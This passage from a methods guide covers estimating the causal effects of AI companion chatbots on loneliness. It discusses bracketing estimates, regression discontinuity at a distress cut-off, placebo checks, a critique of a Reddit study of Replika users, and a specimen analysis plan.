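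Ham and Miratrix applied their guidelines to a study of what happens to mathematics scores when a Missouri school loses its principal. Scores in those schools were already declining before the principal left, so trends were not parallel. Ham and Miratrix concluded that matching had probably reduced the bias. They also found that matching on several earlier outcomes works better than matching on one, because several scores together are more reliable.

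### Reporting a range

The change-score and ANCOVA estimates can serve as the ends of a range, which is 0 to 3 points of harm in the running example.

Economists already knew that, in linear models, the two estimates bracket the true effect if either parallel trends or no confounding given baseline holds. Ding and Li proved the same without assuming linearity, under two checkable conditions. Among light users, each additional baseline point must be associated with less than one additional point at follow-up. The share of people above any given loneliness score must also be larger among heavy users than among light users.

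These conditions guarantee only which estimate is larger. The true effect can still lie outside the range if neither causal assumption holds, for instance if the gap would have widened without heavy use.

The width of the range depends on how stable the outcome is. When Ding and Li reanalysed a study of the minimum wage and restaurant jobs, the estimates ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 extra full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, because employment in one period only weakly predicted employment in the next. In a study of flood relief and German election results, the slope relating one election's results to the previous election's was almost exactly 1, and both methods gave an effect of about 7 percentage points.

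Because readers usually want one number, Park and Sasaki (2026), in *Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs*, suggest a hybrid that matches people on an earlier survey and then compares their changes from baseline to follow-up. The result lies between the estimate from comparing changes without matching and the estimate from matching on the earlier survey alone, provided that the people who receive the treatment are those who would have done worse without it and that outcomes do not keep drifting further apart.

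In the running example, the hybrid estimate is the baseline gap times the difference between two within-group slopes, the slope over one interval minus the slope over two. If people's loneliness changes as it does on the good scale, the estimate is 10 × (0.70 − 0.54), or about 1.6 points. On the noisy scale, both slopes are 0.70, so the estimate is zero.

Park and Sasaki recommend the hybrid because it limits the largest error that a researcher could make by choosing the wrong assumption. That is a sensible reason to report it as the main estimate, but it does not make a value in the middle of the range more likely to be true. Because the hybrid measures change from the baseline, it counts some of people's recovery as a benefit of the chatbot if they sign up during a bad month.

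### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Regression discontinuity is a better option when an app responds automatically to distress. Suppose a classifier scores each user's messages for distress, and the app shows a safety message to everyone who scores above 60. People who score 61 are very similar to people who score 59, and both groups will regress toward the mean by nearly the same amount. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes just below the cut-off and another to those just above it. The vertical gap between the lines at 60 is the estimated effect of the message.

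The lines are necessary because even people with similar scores differ a little. If the outcome is the next week's score and r is 0.7, people at 61 will score on average 1.4 points higher than people at 59, whether or not they see a message. Noise in the classifier does not matter, since the recorded score determines who sees the message.

The main assumption is that nothing else changes at 60. It would fail if the app also switched to a more cautious model at that score, because the researchers could not separate the two effects. They can test for other problems by checking whether age, past use and earlier distress jump at the cut-off, and whether unusually many people score just below it. They can also repeat the analysis at false cut-offs, such as 55, where they should find no effect.

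The design needs a lot of data because it estimates the effect at the cut-off, where each fitted line ends and is least precise. With r = 0.7 and scores spread evenly around the cut-off, detecting a one-point effect takes about 3,200 people on each side, four times as many as in each arm of a randomised trial. The result applies only to people near the cut-off and may not hold for users in severe distress.

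Because people are scored weekly, many who score 59 this week will score above 60 within a month and see the message too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers can either limit follow-up to a week or divide the effect by the difference in the share of people on each side who ever saw the message. If the company has no strong reason to prefer a cut-off of 60 to 58 or 62, it could instead randomly choose who sees the message among people scoring between 58 and 62, much as the SHINE school programme did with pupils near its cut-off.

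### Placebo dates and negative controls

Researchers can look for leftover bias by running their analysis on data where the true effect must be zero. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends using data from periods without an intervention to show the size of regression to the mean. A company that plans to offer a chatbot to people who score above 60 could find the people who scored above 60 in last year's surveys, measure how much their scores later fell, and subtract that amount from the fall among this year's recruits. The two periods should cover the same season and use the same questionnaire.

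A placebo date for people who chose to sign up has to come from earlier in their own histories. Random dates for people who never signed up control for the season, but they do not reproduce the bad week that led someone to download an app.

A negative-control outcome is something the product should not affect, such as satisfaction with local buses. If heavy chatbot users also start out less satisfied with their buses, and an ANCOVA gives a negative estimate for the effect of heavy use on that satisfaction, then a similar bias probably affects the result for loneliness. Finding no effect on bus satisfaction is reassuring only if the baseline gap and the reliability are similar to those for loneliness, since both determine the size of the artifact.

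### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues used several of these methods to study Replika users in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025). They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start of use. They compared posts from the year before that date with posts from the year after. Their three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

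The researchers matched the groups on past activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users, and then applied difference-in-differences. Text classifiers estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The table shows how much more these shares rose among Replika users than in each comparison group, in percentage points:

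| Posts expressing | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with general users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine differences were statistically significant. Agreement across three comparison groups is a strength, because a bias affecting only one group could not explain it. The study also followed people for much longer than most trials do.

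Its greatest weakness is that it treats a person's first forum post as the start of their Replika use. Some people had probably talked to Replika for months before posting, so the "before" year may already include part of its effect. Others may have first posted because something had gone wrong. In February 2023, a month into the period the Replika posts came from, the company abruptly removed the app's erotic roleplay feature, which Yuan and colleagues note caused widespread distress. For anyone who joined a forum to protest, the study would measure the effect of losing that feature rather than the effect of starting to use Replika.

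The forums could also affect the outcome directly. By definition, nobody had posted in a Replika forum before their start date, but the researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories, which would include any Replika forum posts after that date. Suppose 5% of someone's later posts are in Replika forums, and 10% of those express loneliness, compared with 1% of their other posts. The overall share of posts expressing loneliness then rises by 0.45 percentage points, about as much as in the study, even if the person is no lonelier. Repeating the analysis without posts from Replika forums would test this explanation.

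Matching on past distress could also have created some regression to the mean, because Replika users may differ from other Reddit users in lasting ways. This bias was probably modest. Before matching, the groups differed by no more than 0.42 standard deviations on any characteristic. If the correlation between years was 0.7, the false effect would be at most 0.13 standard deviations.

The researchers checked for parallel trends by inspecting smoothed graphs of the matched groups. Smoothing could hide a sharp rise in distress in the last weeks before the start date, and matching on the year before that date makes the groups look alike over that year whether or not their trends would have stayed parallel. A stronger test would be to assign each Replika user a false start date six months earlier and check that no effect appears. The researchers assigned placebo dates to general Reddit users,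 which ensured that both groups covered the same calendar period but did not test for this bias.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that life events could explain the results and that their study cannot establish causality. They also argue that randomly assigning people to a companion is neither practical nor ethical, although Guingrich and Graziano did assign people to use Replika. The Reddit results are a good reason to investigate harm among people attached enough to write about their companions, but they are weak evidence that Replika caused the harm.

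Replika's removal of its roleplay feature would make a better natural experiment, because users did not choose when it happened. Researchers could compare people who had used the feature with people who had used Replika only in other ways, before and after the removal. They would need surveys or usage records, because forum posts would exaggerate the harm, since upset users are more likely to post.

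### A specimen analysis plan

The plan below is for a company that is about to release a companion feature and cannot withhold it from anyone. The company should write the plan before the release.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Target effect | the average effect on loneliness, three months later, of starting to use the feature in a given month compared with not starting that month, among adults who start; the smallest harm of interest is 1 point |
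| Time of baseline | survey a panel every month, beginning three months before release; the baseline is the last survey before first use, as shown by usage logs |
| Comparison group | panel members who have not started by that month, including those who start later |
| Reliability | 1,000 randomly chosen members answer the 20-item loneliness scale twice, a week apart, to estimate the error variance |
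| Primary model | ANCOVA that adjusts for the last three surveys, living arrangements and recent life events, with a correction for measurement error |
| Sensitivity range | the change-score and hybrid estimates, and the primary model with error variances 50% lower and 50% higher |
| Checks for bias | the same analysis with an outcome from before first use, and with a negative-control outcome |
| Missing data | invite and pay everyone equally, including people who have deleted the app; report how different non-respondents would have to be to change the conclusion |
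| Sample size | 1,500 people in each group, of whom about 1,200 should finish |
| Stopping rule | three planned analyses, each with a significance threshold of 0.022 |

The comparison group has to include people who start using the feature later. If the company compared new users only with people who never start, it would exclude many people who were about to become lonely, and the feature would look more harmful than it is.

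Adjusting for three surveys instead of one gives a more accurate estimate of how lonely people usually are. With the noisy scale and a lasting gap of 10 points, it would reduce the false harm from 3 points to 1.25, even before the correction for measurement error. Including the latest survey separately, rather than only the average of the three, also helps adjust for a recent bad month.

Missing answers could easily hide an effect of the size the company is looking for. If a fifth of new users do not respond, and they are 5 points lonelier than the analysis assumes, the true harm is 1 point greater than the estimate.

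The lower significance threshold is needed because repeated analyses produce more false alarms. Testing three times at the usual 5% level would give about an 11% chance of finding an effect when there is none. Under this plan, the company stops new sign-ups if both the primary and the change-score estimates show significant harm at any of the three analyses. If only one does, the result depends on an assumption that the company cannot check with its data, so it should delay the feature for a random group of new users to test whether the feature causes harm. The company should review reports of serious harm to individual users immediately rather than wait for a planned analysis.
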